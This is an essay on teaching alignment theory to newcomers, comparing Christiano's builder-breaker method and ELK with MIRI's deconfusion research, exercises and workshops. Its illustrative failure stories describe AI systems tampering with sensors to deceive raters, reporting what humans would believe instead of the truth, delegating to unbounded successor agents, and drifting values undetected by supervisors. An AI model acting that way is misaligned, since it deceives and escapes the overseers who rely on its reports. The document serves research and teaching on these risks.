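# Teaching alignment theory to newcomers: builder-breaker practice compared with deconfusion research

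## The two research styles and what it means to teach them

AI alignment is the technical problem of designing, training and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce the outcomes their creators want and no others (Rice and Manheim, 2022, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*). Researchers worry most about a system that deceives its overseers and resists correction. No known method rules this out for a system that understands the world better than its overseers do.

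Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Others work with pen and paper, in two different styles. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a style called builder-breaker, in which he proposes a scheme for training a safe AI and then looks for a case where it fails. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation, think the field's basic concepts are still too muddled to base a scheme on, so they try to clarify the concepts first, which they call deconfusion. A beginner may not be able to learn both styles, or to learn them equally fast.

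### Builder-breaker

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He wants an algorithm that needs only slightly more resources than the unsafe way of getting the same capability, and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in deception and resistance to correction. One such story is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely the story is. This worst-case standard resembles the computer science practice of judging an algorithm by the input on which it runs slowest.

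In Christiano's simplest example, developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show after an AI takes a given action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos rate highly. In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans therefore involve gaining influence in ways no rater can see, then using it to feed the cameras a fiction that looks better than any real future, and the search picks one of those plans. Christiano does not claim to know when or whether this would happen, but the story contradicts nothing he knows about the world, which is enough for him to drop plain human feedback and look for another approach.

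Failure stories can also turn out to be implausible. Christiano tested a later proposal, which searches only for models of the world that a human can understand, by imagining an AI that makes its predictions by simulating everything at the level of atoms. This story failed because no computer can run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that contains that computer. He then revised the story so that the AI uses a model that is simpler than an atomic one but still alien to human thinking, and he could not dismiss this version.

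Sooner or later one side runs out of ideas. Christiano's advice for that moment depends on who is stuck:

- If no failure story comes to mind for some class of algorithms, try to tell one that sinks the whole class.
- If that fails, add detail to the algorithm, since a concrete algorithm is easier to break than a vague one.
- If the algorithm is now precise and still has no failure story, implement it and see how it works in practice.
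- If every algorithm looks doomed, study the failure stories and design a new algorithm around the difficulties in them.
- If no new algorithm comes, fill in the stories until they either hold together or contradict themselves. This may turn up an assumption about the world that is worth making openly, and any story that violates it can go.
- If the stories survive and there is still nothing to propose, try to unify them into an account of why alignment might be impossible.

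Christiano counts the last of these as a second "victory condition". He put the chance of finding a strategy that passes his test at 25–50%, which he knew many readers would think far too high. He also suggested that the worst case might be the easier problem, because inventing one story of failure often takes less time than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. A learner can therefore make many attempts in a short time, without a computing budget.

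Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), turned the alternation into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker" and applied it to a single problem. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not forecast the video so accurately. ELK is the problem of training the system to report such facts when asked.

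The builder's obvious opening is to attach a "reporter" to the predictor, train it on situations simple enough that people are sure of the right answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. The builder wants a translator, a reporter that puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The breaker replies that training could instead produce a *human simulator*, a reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. In every training example the person believes the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data doesn't favour the honest one. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice. Then the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

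To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the scenario is implausible. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new scenario. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. When ARC invited outsiders to submit strategies in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could still describe a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of.

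This is closer to a procedure than most advice on how to do research. But Mark Xu concedes in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* that neither Christiano's post nor the ELK report, which Xu co-wrote, gives much detail on the steps beyond proposing solutions and generating counterexamples. A beginner would most like to know how to come up with good solutions and counterexamples.

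### Deconfusion

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, defined deconfusion in its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he was no longer confused, though he was a lesser mathematician than they were, because he had learned better concepts built by later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor.

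Soares concludes that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, and he is surely right. But the student in his example receives a finished concept, and making a new one is a different skill. A course in set theory doesn't train students to invent concepts as Cantor did. When people ask whether a newcomer can learn deconfusion, they are asking whether the newcomer can learn to make new concepts.

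MIRI does deconfusion research because it thinks words like "optimisation", and the idea of "aiming" an optimiser at a goal, are not yet precise enough to build on. Proponents compare the present situation to planning a Moon landing without calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Rice and Manheim distinguish several arguments for the work that are often conflated. In the deconfusion argument itself, alignment requires clearer thinking about minds and agency, but not necessarily an exact theory. More ambitious arguments require a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from scratch, or to predict what any agent will do. Researchers have disagreed about which of these aims MIRI's work was meant to serve, which probably made it harder for newcomers to join.

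*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the concept of an agent to show what it is like to be confused. Its character Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside the game, presses buttons, sees pixels, and can hold the whole game in his head. Standard theories of rational choice fit him well because he has a function *f* from actions to payoffs and picks the action *a* that maximizes *f(a)*. Another character, Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Her choice of action is also a fact about that world, so there is no function outside her into which she can feed her options.

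This quickly causes problems. Suppose Emmy knows that she will not take action *A*, so *P(A)* = 0. The usual way to work out what would follow if she did take it is to compute *P(B|A)* = *P(B and A)*/*P(A)*, but this gives 0/0, which is undefined.

A stranger case is the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and more money is better. It can read its own source code and that of its small world, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, this reasonable-looking program always takes the 5.

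To see why, let *S* be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If *S* had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5. Both halves of *S* would then be true, the first because the program takes the 5 and gets 5, and the second because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. The program can itself prove that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove this can also prove *S*. So the program finds a proof of *S* and takes the 5, and giving it more time to think does not correct the error.

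A breaker would recognise this as a counterexample, but nobody was hoping to deploy the program. Its failure matters to Demski and Garrabrant because it shows that "what would happen if I acted otherwise" has no good definition yet for an agent that can reason about itself.

### Security mindset

Both styles owe something to computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by MIRI and written by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides the security expert's skill into the two parts named in its title. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking them. A paranoid programmer who worries that someone will steal the password file encrypts it and hides the key, so a thief has to steal both. A programmer with security mindset has the computer store only a one-way scramble of each password, which is enough to check a login and mostly removes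 the worry about who can read the file.

Security mindset is the habit of looking for a positive argument that a system is safe, based on few and plausible assumptions, instead of patching known attacks. Yudkowsky suggests writing that argument down and removing every phrase that expresses a hope. For example, "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two factual claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The writer can then ask whether they believe each claim.

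His security expert, Coral, says that adversarial reasoning is the easier half to teach, though plenty of people never master it. There are classroom exercises for it. One professor set an exam question asking for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students would have to find a way to cheat. Asked how to train the deeper half, Coral offers the writing exercise above, but when pressed on whether it works, she answers "Maaaybe?" This is one experienced person's guess, expressed through a character, rather than data, but it is consistent with the claim this section will make.

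Commenters on Christiano's post discussed where builder-breaker falls on this scale. One reader proposed a series of increasingly strict standards for accepting a scheme. Under the weakest, people accept a scheme because they can tell a story about how it works. Under stricter standards, they must have searched for failures and found none that is likely, then none that is plausible, then none that is physically possible. The strictest requires an argument from concrete premises that the scheme will not fail. Christiano replied that plausible and possible failures differ only by degree, and that the positive argument is a later stage of the same process, because after searching long enough without finding a failure story, one starts to ask why there seem to be none. Whether people who practise applying the weaker standards go on to meet the stricter ones is an empirical question.

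### Legibility and trainability

A task is *legible* if a newcomer can tell what to do next and when they have finished. A result is legible if someone other than its author can judge how good it is. *Trainability* is how much people improve at a skill through practice, as opposed to being selected because they already have it.

The mathematics of a result can be much more legible than the deconfusion it provides. Logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, comes with theorems that any competent logician can check. But Soares was excited by the method because it left people a little less confused about how such reasoning could work at all, not because of the theorems. He admits that outsiders have to accept this mostly on abstract argument, with few concrete demonstrations, and adds that a clarified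 idea tends to sound obvious once somebody has stated it.

Builder-breaker is not perfectly legible either. Christiano calls his own problem statement "incredibly imprecise", and it leaves unclear what counts as a plausible story. He takes comfort from early cryptography, where people told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret long before they had exact definitions of secrecy.

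Whether a skill can be trained needs its own evidence, because people might practise a clear task without getting better at it. MIRI's hiring shows how hard it is to separate training from selection. By Soares's account, before 2018 MIRI required new staff to match its research taste extremely closely, and knew how to speed up its work only with an unusual kind of mathematician. Selecting people this way doesn't show that the skill is hard to teach, since an organisation that only selects never finds out what it could have taught. Similarly, when a training programme admits gifted people, their later good work doesn't show that the programme taught them the skill.

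Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, uses "legible" in another sense, to describe problems that company leaders and policymakers can understand. He argues that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand remains open, but may deploy it despite one they don't understand, so solving the legible problems may only bring deployment forward. His argument is about which problems deserve effort. A student can find ELK a clear exercise even if no policymaker has heard of it. Dai suspects that problems obscure to leaders are often obscure to researchers and funders too, so the two senses may overlap in practice, but evidence that a problem is legible in one sense doesn't show that it is legible in the other.

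### The claim under test

The argument for starting newcomers on builder-breaker has three premises:

1. Newcomers to theory need tasks they can start on, feedback on their ideas, and standards that other people share.
2. Builder-breaker supplies these.
3. Deconfusion does not.

All three claims are open to doubt. Soares's own heroes count against the idea that anyone *needs* shared standards. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, guided by intuitions he could not formalise, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into equations. But Faraday was exceptional, and people who worked that way without success have left fewer traces. Builder-breaker gives a beginner useful feedback only if the beginner, or someone nearby, can tell a plausible failure story from a bad one. Soares partly concedes the point about deconfusion when he remarks that MIRI's newer research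 directions "give out [their] own guideposts" more than its older agenda did. Yet the five-and-ten problem looks like a decent exercise, because a student who knows some logic can change the program, work out what it does, and get a definite answer.

The two styles are also idealisations, and neither MIRI nor ARC fits its label exactly. In 2018, MIRI was writing software to test its intuitions and recruiting engineers to help. Christiano expects to refine his definitions as he goes, and a researcher at ARC now describes a hoped-for pipeline that would estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure from the structure it acquires in training. Someone who studied theory at either place would have learned some of both styles.

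Even if all three premises hold, they support only the conclusion that a beginner can start builder-breaker practice sooner than deconfusion research. They don't show whether the practice then makes the beginner better at builder-breaker, or at the conceptual work that MIRI thinks has to come first.

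## Concrete tasks: what each style gives a newcomer to do

Teachers of both styles have written down the exercises they set beginners, sometimes including how many minutes to spend on each step. Deconfusion gives newcomers plenty of concrete exercises, and some are easier to begin than the builder-breaker ones.

### Langosco's exercise

*An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk* (Langosco, 2023) gives the fullest instructions for practising builder-breaker. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Nobody had an AGI to experiment on in 2023, so Langosco offered the exercise as a substitute for the experiments other scientists learn from. He had run an earlier version as a workshop.

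In the *builder phase*, the learner writes a plausible story in which AGI doesn't kill or disempower humanity. The story can be a rough outline, and it may rely on governance as well as engineering. Langosco's example is an *oracle*, an AI that only makes predictions and never acts in the world. The builder argues that an oracle would be very useful and would have no reason to act against people because it has no agency.

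In the *breaker phase*, the learner fills in the details, such as what the lab plans to do with its oracle, and looks for a critical flaw. For example, six months later a competitor might build an AGI that does act in the world. That system could cause a catastrophe however careful the first lab was, and the proposal contains nothing to prevent it.

A promising idea may survive one flaw, so the learner tries to repair it and then looks for flaws in the new version. In Langosco's second version, the lab trains the oracle to answer questions such as whether a given research programme would have catastrophic consequences, and what would happen if somebody tried to persuade a particular person to abandon it. The lab can then use the oracle to find out that a competitor is close to deploying something dangerous, and to work out what to say to stop them.

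Langosco leaves the next breaker phase to the reader. A reader who knows the ELK problem can readily object that people can't check the answers to such questions, so training might produce an oracle that says whatever its trainers would believe. Without that background, the reader has to come up with the objection independently, which took ARC's researchers much longer than an afternoon.

Langosco expects people to get stuck and gives advice for each phase. A learner with no proposal, which he says is common, can write down roughly what they expect to happen if someone develops AGI. If the story ends badly, they have a failure scenario and can look for a fix. They can also borrow a proposal from an optimist or a published plan. A learner who can't find a flaw should go through different kinds of failure or show the proposal to critics. If the flaw looks impossible to repair, the learner should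 consult people who like similar ideas. If those people can't repair it either, Langosco congratulates the learner on completing the exercise and tells them to start again with a new idea.

He adds the rule that learners must rely only on their own understanding during the exercise, and set aside until later the thought that cleverer people have already considered the matter.

This is looser than the game in the ELK report. The flaw in the example isn't a counterexample in Christiano's sense, because the oracle never deceives anyone and the disaster comes from a different company's AI. Langosco is somewhat dissatisfied with the example because the flaw is too obvious to need much detail. Readers of his post suggested ways to make the breaker's job more definite. One advised imagining how an ordinary human would get round the scheme and, if that fails, how a human who can make ten copies of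 themselves and think ten times as fast would do it.

Another reader quoted a narrower game proposed by Soares, about an AI trained to avoid some kind of dangerous action. An attacker describes how the AI might take such an action anyway once deployed. A defender replies that an AI that crude would also have misbehaved during training, and that training would have corrected it. The attacker must then describe a subtler failure, or a different lesson the AI could have drawn from the same training. The attacker wins if the defender has to assume exotic and unlikely training data. The defender wins if the attacker has to assume that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the failure comes so late that people could already have used the AI to end the danger. The players still have to agree on what is exotic or unnatural, but each knows what they are trying to make the other concede.

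### Wentworth's six-week programme

One course taught both styles to the same people. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, ran it in late 2022 within MATS (then called SERI MATS), a mentorship programme for new alignment researchers. Participants met online four times a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour and sometimes for up to two. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by a participant named Rohan, records the instructions for nearly every session and his opinion of most of them.

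| Week | Task | Rohan's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a disagreement about alignment with one partner after another | Found that he mostly had no views of his own ready |
| 1 | Alignment Game Tree: list proposals and break them | Needs proposals, and their weaknesses, off the top of one's head |
| 1 | Write a program for an infinitely fast computer, for example one that finds a neural network's goals | "Ok"; had no idea how to start writing |
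| 1 | Place a cup to catch a ball that rolls off a ramp, in as few tries as possible | Fun, with a couple of lessons |
| 2 | Train a small image classifier, then measure and interpret how its loss or outputs respond to changes in its parameters | Difficult; did not get far |
| 3 | Learn a mathematical topic slightly beyond one's grasp and write it up | Very good prompt; did not finish the write-up |
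| 3 | Compare a reader's mental picture of a draft with the intended one | Good; showed him what he had explained badly |
| 4 | Define "boundary" mathematically | Very useful and fun |
| 4 | Find new examples of a concept while a partner asks for detail | Pretty good, but much better for some concepts than others |
| 4 | State a conjecture and prove it | Exciting; could not find a suitable conjecture |
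| 5 | Find a real-world analogy for an alignment strategy | Promising, but good analogies were hard to find |
| 5 | Invent a measuring instrument for alignment | Came up with little that interested him |
| 5 | Write down everything one knows about alignment | Great; wanted more than an hour |
| 6 | Answer questions about which problems matter most, then make a plan | Useful, but he felt unable to make great plans |

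Builder-breaker took up two sessions, one on the game tree in week 1 and one returning to it in week 5. Work on formalising concepts took up all four sessions of week 4, so Wentworth evidently thought deconfusion offered enough tasks.

Rohan's report is one person's diary, and he warns that other participants had different experiences. A fellow participant commented that they had struggled to finish the same exercises in the time. Both had already got into a selective programme, and nobody graded the definitions and objections that the group produced. Writing about an earlier run of similar workshops in *MATS Models*, Wentworth (2022) said that people reported "pretty high value" from doing each one once, but that he had no idea whether the workshops taught the skills in a lasting way. Rohan saw for himself whether a newcomer could get started on a task, so his report is good evidence about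 that, but it is poor evidence about whether the task made anyone better at research.

### The Alignment Game Tree

For the game tree exercise, two or three people share a document. One lists as many alignment proposals as they can, and the others write objections beneath each one. The proposer adds patches beneath the objections, the critics attack the patches, and they continue in this way, aiming for breadth over depth. Wentworth describes the result as a game between humanity and Nature. He expects the tree to become unmanageable quickly, at which point the players should stop and look for bottlenecks that appear on many branches.

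In the week 5 session, participants first read about obstacles other researchers had described, then played again and asked which failures recurred across proposals. Wentworth calls these "taut constraints" and thinks they are the core problems that researchers have to address directly.

*Alignment Game Tree*, a document by one group of players, contains seven proposals, most argued in only a few lines. One is to build an AI that does a single limited task with limited resources and a five-minute timer, so that it has no time for anything ambitious. The breaker replies that the AI could hand its task to another five-minute agent, which hands it to another in an endless chain, or to an agent with no limit. The builder suggests banning successor agents, then notices that this requires rigorously specifying what a successor is. Another patch is to make the AI truly value finishing within five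 minutes. The breaker answers that defining "cares about doing it in 5min" may be as hard as aligning the AI.

This is a good exchange for beginners. Within a few moves of builder-breaker, the players reach a deconfusion problem, and the exchange ends with a request for two definitions. Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* divides the game into an informal early stage and a formal late stage, and this branch stops about where the formal stage would begin.

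Another branch relies on supervision. A group of smart people can understand an AI slightly smarter than any one of them, so perhaps each generation of AIs can supervise a slightly smarter one. The breaker asks what happens if capabilities suddenly generalise and alignment doesn't, and the builder concedes that the plan would then fail. But if progress is gradual, the builder argues, a group of agents at intelligence level *n* can supervise one at level *n* + 1, so by induction people can supervise agents of any intelligence. The breaker then describes an AI whose values drift too slightly at each step for any supervisor to notice. The builder hopes that sufficiently well-behaved agents will not want to drift, and the breaker asks how anyone could know that.

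The group also proposed deconfusion itself, which meant defining agency rigorously and then proving theorems about when neural networks become agents. The builder hopes the definition will help people recognise a network's goals. The breaker asks what happens if those goals make no sense to humans, or if people mistakenly think a goal is aligned.

Most of the eight replies the group labelled "breaker" are questions of this sort. Only two plainly describe something the AI does, namely handing its task to another agent and letting its values drift. Under ARC's rules, "How do we know?" would not win a round, because the breaker has to supply a scenario and defend it. The players followed a simple procedure, but they often expressed doubt about the proposals without giving a concrete story of how one would fail.

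Garrett, Chu and Johannes, a team from Wentworth's summer 2022 group, were less impressed by the exercise than he was. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, they report that their tree "did not lend much insight into what to work on". Their criticisms tended to apply to only one proposal, and most of the arguments were about whether a proposal really had a given problem. Wentworth's instructions depend on the same obstacles recurring across proposals, which mostly didn't happen in this team's tree.

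### Defining a boundary in ten minutes

The theory week began with a post by Andrew Critch arguing that utility theory lacks a concept of boundaries. For Critch, a boundary is roughly what separates a living thing or an institution from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell. Participants read the post beforehand, then had about ten minutes in groups of two or three to write a mathematical definition of a boundary. The definition had to be precise, make as few assumptions as possible, and have the properties needed for Critch's intended uses of the concept.

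After about five minutes of comparing answers, everyone adopted one group's definition and tried to make it more precise or find outright mistakes in it. That definition used the notion of power or control, so the participants next tried to define that too. Wentworth then gave them an application, a "boxed" AI that interacts with the world only through specific channels and doesn't try to acquire others. They had to work out how their definition related to such an AI and what it implied about building one. Finally, they asked what would go wrong if someone relied heavily on their definition.

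Rohan had never thought to try anything like this, and he was surprised by how manageable it felt to come up with interesting ideas. None of the participants thought they had found the "True Name" of a boundary, Wentworth's term for a definition that captures a concept well enough to be relied on. But in a single session they had produced a definition, searched it for flaws and tried to use it. In searching for flaws they took the breaker's role, applied to a definition instead of a scheme.

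In the next two sessions, participants practiced inspecting concepts. In one, a participant spent ten minutes listing things they had never before thought of as examples of a concept. A partner, whom Wentworth calls the "duck" after the rubber duck programmers explain their bugs to, made small requests, such as for a more concrete case. In the other, participants took a formal definition and asked what could change about something without affecting whether it satisfied the definition, and whether that matched the ordinary concept. They also asked what kind of data structure could represent the thing, and what inputs and outputs it would have.

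The week ended with the conjecture workshop, where participants had to make a claim using high-level concepts such as boundaries, translate it into mathematics and prove it. Rohan found the idea exciting but couldn't quickly think of a suitable claim, so he worked with a statement that "didn't really make sense".

Wentworth's instructions for such a workshop, written that summer, are for two people. One has an intuitive argument, and the other helps to draw it out without adding ideas, mainly by asking for physical examples to the point of being annoying.

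1. The person with the argument tells a concrete story. In Wentworth's example, a host wants ten people, who could all be doing many other things, in one room on one night.
2. They make a concrete claim about the story. The host's actions have to agree with each other, because if half the invitations give a different time or place, the party fails.
3. They state the claim in general. To steer part of the world into a small set of possible states, a system's actions must consistently "point in the same direction".
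4. They make it formal. Wentworth's attempt is that many of the host's actions must choose an outcome in the top few per cent by *E*[log *P′*(*X*)], where *P′* is a probability distribution over states of the world in which the party succeeds. In other words, many of the actions have to be among those whose results best fit a world with the party in it.
5. They "wiggle" the example, varying it wherever the mathematics leaves freedom, and check that the story allows the same freedom. The host can move the party to another night, for instance, but only by changing all ten invitations.

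In a comment on Rohan's report, Wentworth said that this was the only workshop whose implementation he had "qualitatively messed up". Stating a conjecture usually means assuming some properties and claiming that others follow from them. Many participants formalized an intuitive concept but didn't claim that anything followed from it, so they had nothing to prove. This is like defining an even number as a whole number divisible by two without going on to say that the sum of two even numbers is even.

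Wentworth had run the workshop before with people chosen differently, and found that they needed very different help. He thought he should have emphasized the two sets of properties much more. The order of work may also have mattered. His summer instructions put the claim at the second step, before any mathematics, whereas the autumn participants had just spent three sessions on definitions. Either way, the teaching was partly at fault, and one unsuccessful attempt is weak evidence that beginners can't do this kind of work.

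### MIRI's exercises and reading guide

MIRI (2018) recommended that beginners start with its research guide or with a set of exercises by its researcher Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant's *Fixed Points* has about 30 exercises on theorems that guarantee a *fixed point*, an input that a function leaves unchanged. The mathematics goes little further than a first course in each subject the exercises cover.

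In the opening exercise, edges join a row of points into a path. Each point is blue or green, and the leftmost point is blue and the rightmost is green. The learner has to show that an odd number of edges join points of different colours. From left to right, the colour changes at each such edge and nowhere else. It starts blue and ends green, so it must change an odd number of times.

Two exercises later, the learner has to show that any continuous function *f* from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Let *g(x)* = *f(x)* − *x*. This can't be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in the interval, and there *f(x)* = *x*. The learner also has to explain why the result fails if the interval leaves out its endpoints. The function *f(x)* = *x*/2 shows this, because its only fixed point is 0, which is no longer in the interval.

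These exercises are about as clear as tasks get, because the learner knows what to prove and is done once it is proved. LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems*, an index page on the forum where Garrabrant posted them, lists 51 comments under the set that includes these two, and many of the comments offer solutions. But Garrabrant says the exercises aren't directly connected to AI safety. He thinks they prepare people to think about the theory of agents, where such theorems come up often. For example, MIRI's researchers used one such theorem to construct logical inductors. One solver who found the exercises very helpful still doubted that they were much use for alignment.

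In the fixed-point exercises, the learner practises proving theorems that other people have already stated. Much of the difficulty in deconfusion research is working out what to state, and Wentworth's participants got stuck at that step. Garrabrant has already done that step for the exercises, so it is clearer when a learner has finished them than it is for any other task in this comparison.

Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* leaves a similar gap. It lists textbook chapters on set theory, logic and probability, then papers on each of MIRI's topics. Soares tells readers to learn the basics, pick one topic that interests them and study it in depth. The next step for people who wanted to join MIRI without attending one of its workshops was to read the posts on its research forum, "note the open problems people are working on, and solve one". He warns that the posts can be opaque because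 researchers wrote them for colleagues with the same background.

Some of those problems are easy to state. Soares gives the example of a tiny universe, written as a computer program, that contains an agent. The agent can choose One, Two or Three, which lead to low, medium and high payoffs respectively. It mistakenly believes that Two gives the high payoff, so it chooses Two and gets the medium one. The reader's task is to say, from the program alone, which action is best for the agent.

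The program makes the agent choose Two every time, although the answer looks like Three, so the reader faces the same problem as Emmy in *Embedded Agency*. Anyone who can program can understand the task, but a newcomer can't know what a complete answer would look like.

By 2019, a note at the top of the guide said that MIRI had only lightly updated it since 2015, and by 2022 another note told new readers to start elsewhere. The guide shows what MIRI asked of newcomers in the mid-2010s more than how people enter the field now.

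### Where beginners get stuck

The opening instructions, "list proposals and break them" and "define a boundary", are equally clear, but builder-breaker requires more prior knowledge, despite its reputation as the accessible style. Rohan thought the game tree required a stock of proposals in memory, whereas one assigned post was enough preparation for the boundaries exercise. That may reflect something about Rohan, who came away preferring theory and writing to experiments, but other people describe the same obstacle. A reader of *MATS Models* had trouble imagining how to start a game tree and guessed that one would take the common approaches from a list. The person who announced a two-hour public session of the exercise on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that it might work less well for people without a basic understanding of AI safety.

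This obstacle is fairly easy to remove. Rohan suggests keeping descriptions of existing proposals open in another window while playing, which is also a decent way to learn them. The ELK report goes further and supplies the problem, an opening strategy and a counterexample to it, so a reader can start by responding to the counterexample.

The styles differ more in how a task ends. A round of builder-breaker can end in failure and still be complete, because finding a fatal flaw counts as a result. The boundaries session ended when time ran out, with everyone agreeing that the definition wasn't right yet. But it included shorter rounds in which participants looked for mistakes in the shared definition or asked what would go wrong if someone relied on it, and those rounds could also end with a result when someone found a mistake. They could do this because Critch had explained what the concept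 was for and Wentworth had added the boxed AI. Without a stated use, they would have had little besides their own intuitions to test the definition against.

Garrett and colleagues' experience suggests what happens when beginners have to find both a concept and a use for it themselves. Dissatisfied with the game tree, they drew a tree of problems instead, starting from "Alignment" and repeatedly asking what made each problem hard. Many branches ended at a concept nobody could define, such as agency or optimisation. So they decided to look for a general method of finding True Names and test it by having people use it to define toy concepts such as roundness. They soon dropped this as a bad project. Next they tried to improve information theory by adapting logical induction or a related theory, but when Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment, they didn't have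 a good one. Their third choice was an experiment comparing a language model's internal weights before and after a kind of training that seems to make it more agent-like.

One lesson they drew was to decide in advance what success would look like. Their example was a deconfusion project on optimisation, which might succeed if it produced a way to measure how much optimisation an agent does, and the measurements agreed with people's intuitions. A newcomer could use this criterion to decide when to stop, and Critch and Wentworth had provided the same sort of criterion for boundaries. Beginners can look up alignment proposals, but they will usually need somebody more experienced to give them a concept worth defining and a use to test the definition against.

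## Feedback: how a learner finds out that an idea is wrong

A learner who has found a flaw in a scheme or written a definition needs to know whether the flaw is real or the definition is any good. Feedback on such work varies in speed, source and accuracy. A programmer who leaves out a bracket gets an error message within a second, and compilers are almost never wrong about missing brackets. A student whose supervisor frowns at an idea gets feedback just as quickly, but learns only what the supervisor thinks.

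### The case for builder-breaker

Christiano argues for builder-breaker on the grounds that people can invent failure stories quickly. Langosco focuses more on how its feedback can stand in for the feedback scientists get from reality. He writes that scientists in training test their ideas against reality repeatedly until they know which methods tend to work, how to read an experiment and when to trust their own proofs. His exercise was the best approximation to this process that he knew of. After enough rounds, he expects patterns in the flaws to reveal the hard parts of the problem. He bases this on his own experience and didn't measure whether it holds for other people.

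A commenter on *My research methodology* doubted that builder-breaker is faster, because a safe scheme has to survive every plausible failure story, and showing that it does probably requires understanding how the model behaves after all. Christiano replied that researchers can iterate quickly until failure stories become hard to find, and that they are still a long way from that point. This is a good answer for beginners, because their schemes break easily.

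Another comment on the post compared the method to a technique from research on programming languages. The aim is to show that some scheme *x* is safe in every plausible world *y*, which is hard to do directly because it involves both a "some" and an "every". The technique splits the job up:

1. Choose a scheme *x* and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world *y* in which *x* fails. If there is none, *x* is the answer.
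3. Otherwise, add *y* to the list, find a new *x* that works in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

In programming, software can often do step 2, the search for a counterexample, and either find one or establish that none exists. In alignment, a person does the search. Under the worst-case standard, a learner who finds a good counterexample knows that the scheme is wrong, but a learner who finds none has established very little, because there may be a counterexample they haven't thought of yet.

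### Recognising a counterexample

This assumes that the learner can tell a good counterexample from a bad one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the method, asked Christiano how he knew when a failure story was compelling enough that he should go back to looking for a new algorithm.

Shah's example was iterated amplification, Christiano's earlier proposal in which AI assistants help people judge an AI's work by splitting hard questions into easier ones. Around 2016, several people pointed to translation as a hard case. A model can learn to translate by training on an enormous amount of text, but a person who knows only one of the languages can't check the result, even if many assistants each take a small piece of the job. Shah thought a later essay by Christiano mostly stated this objection more clearly, so he wanted to know what had changed.

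Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". But by his own account he took a long time to see how much this story mattered. He remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in 2016. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, and by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. So the person who knew the method best had a counterexample for more than a year before he changed his mind about the proposal. He had moved to applied work in the meantime, which accounts for much of the delay. He also said that he'd had only a vague idea of what a safe system would have to do, and had to work through many examples before he felt confident about it.

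Later in the discussion, Shah worried that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a training algorithm produces. A model might learn a rule of thumb that works in the wide range of circumstances its designers considered but fails in one they didn't. As far as Shah could see, this story was plausible by Christiano's standard and would rule out any scheme.

Christiano said he also starts from a story about as empty as that one and then tries to fill it in. He describes a particular model that training might have produced, which behaves well during training and kills people afterwards. Then he tries to undermine the story by showing that some other model would have done better in training or been easier to learn. If the story survives, he adds more detail. He can't specify a billion parameters, so if the story survives a limited number of attempts, he accepts it as plausible enough.

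Christiano agreed that deciding when to stop adding detail takes discretion. Shah answered that he didn't think he could replicate Christiano's intuitions yet, though he meant this as a remark about himself and not a criticism of the method. It is still a serious problem for teaching. Shah summarized other people's alignment research for a newsletter, so he had seen far more proposals than any newcomer has. If he couldn't tell when to stop, a beginner working alone is unlikely to either.

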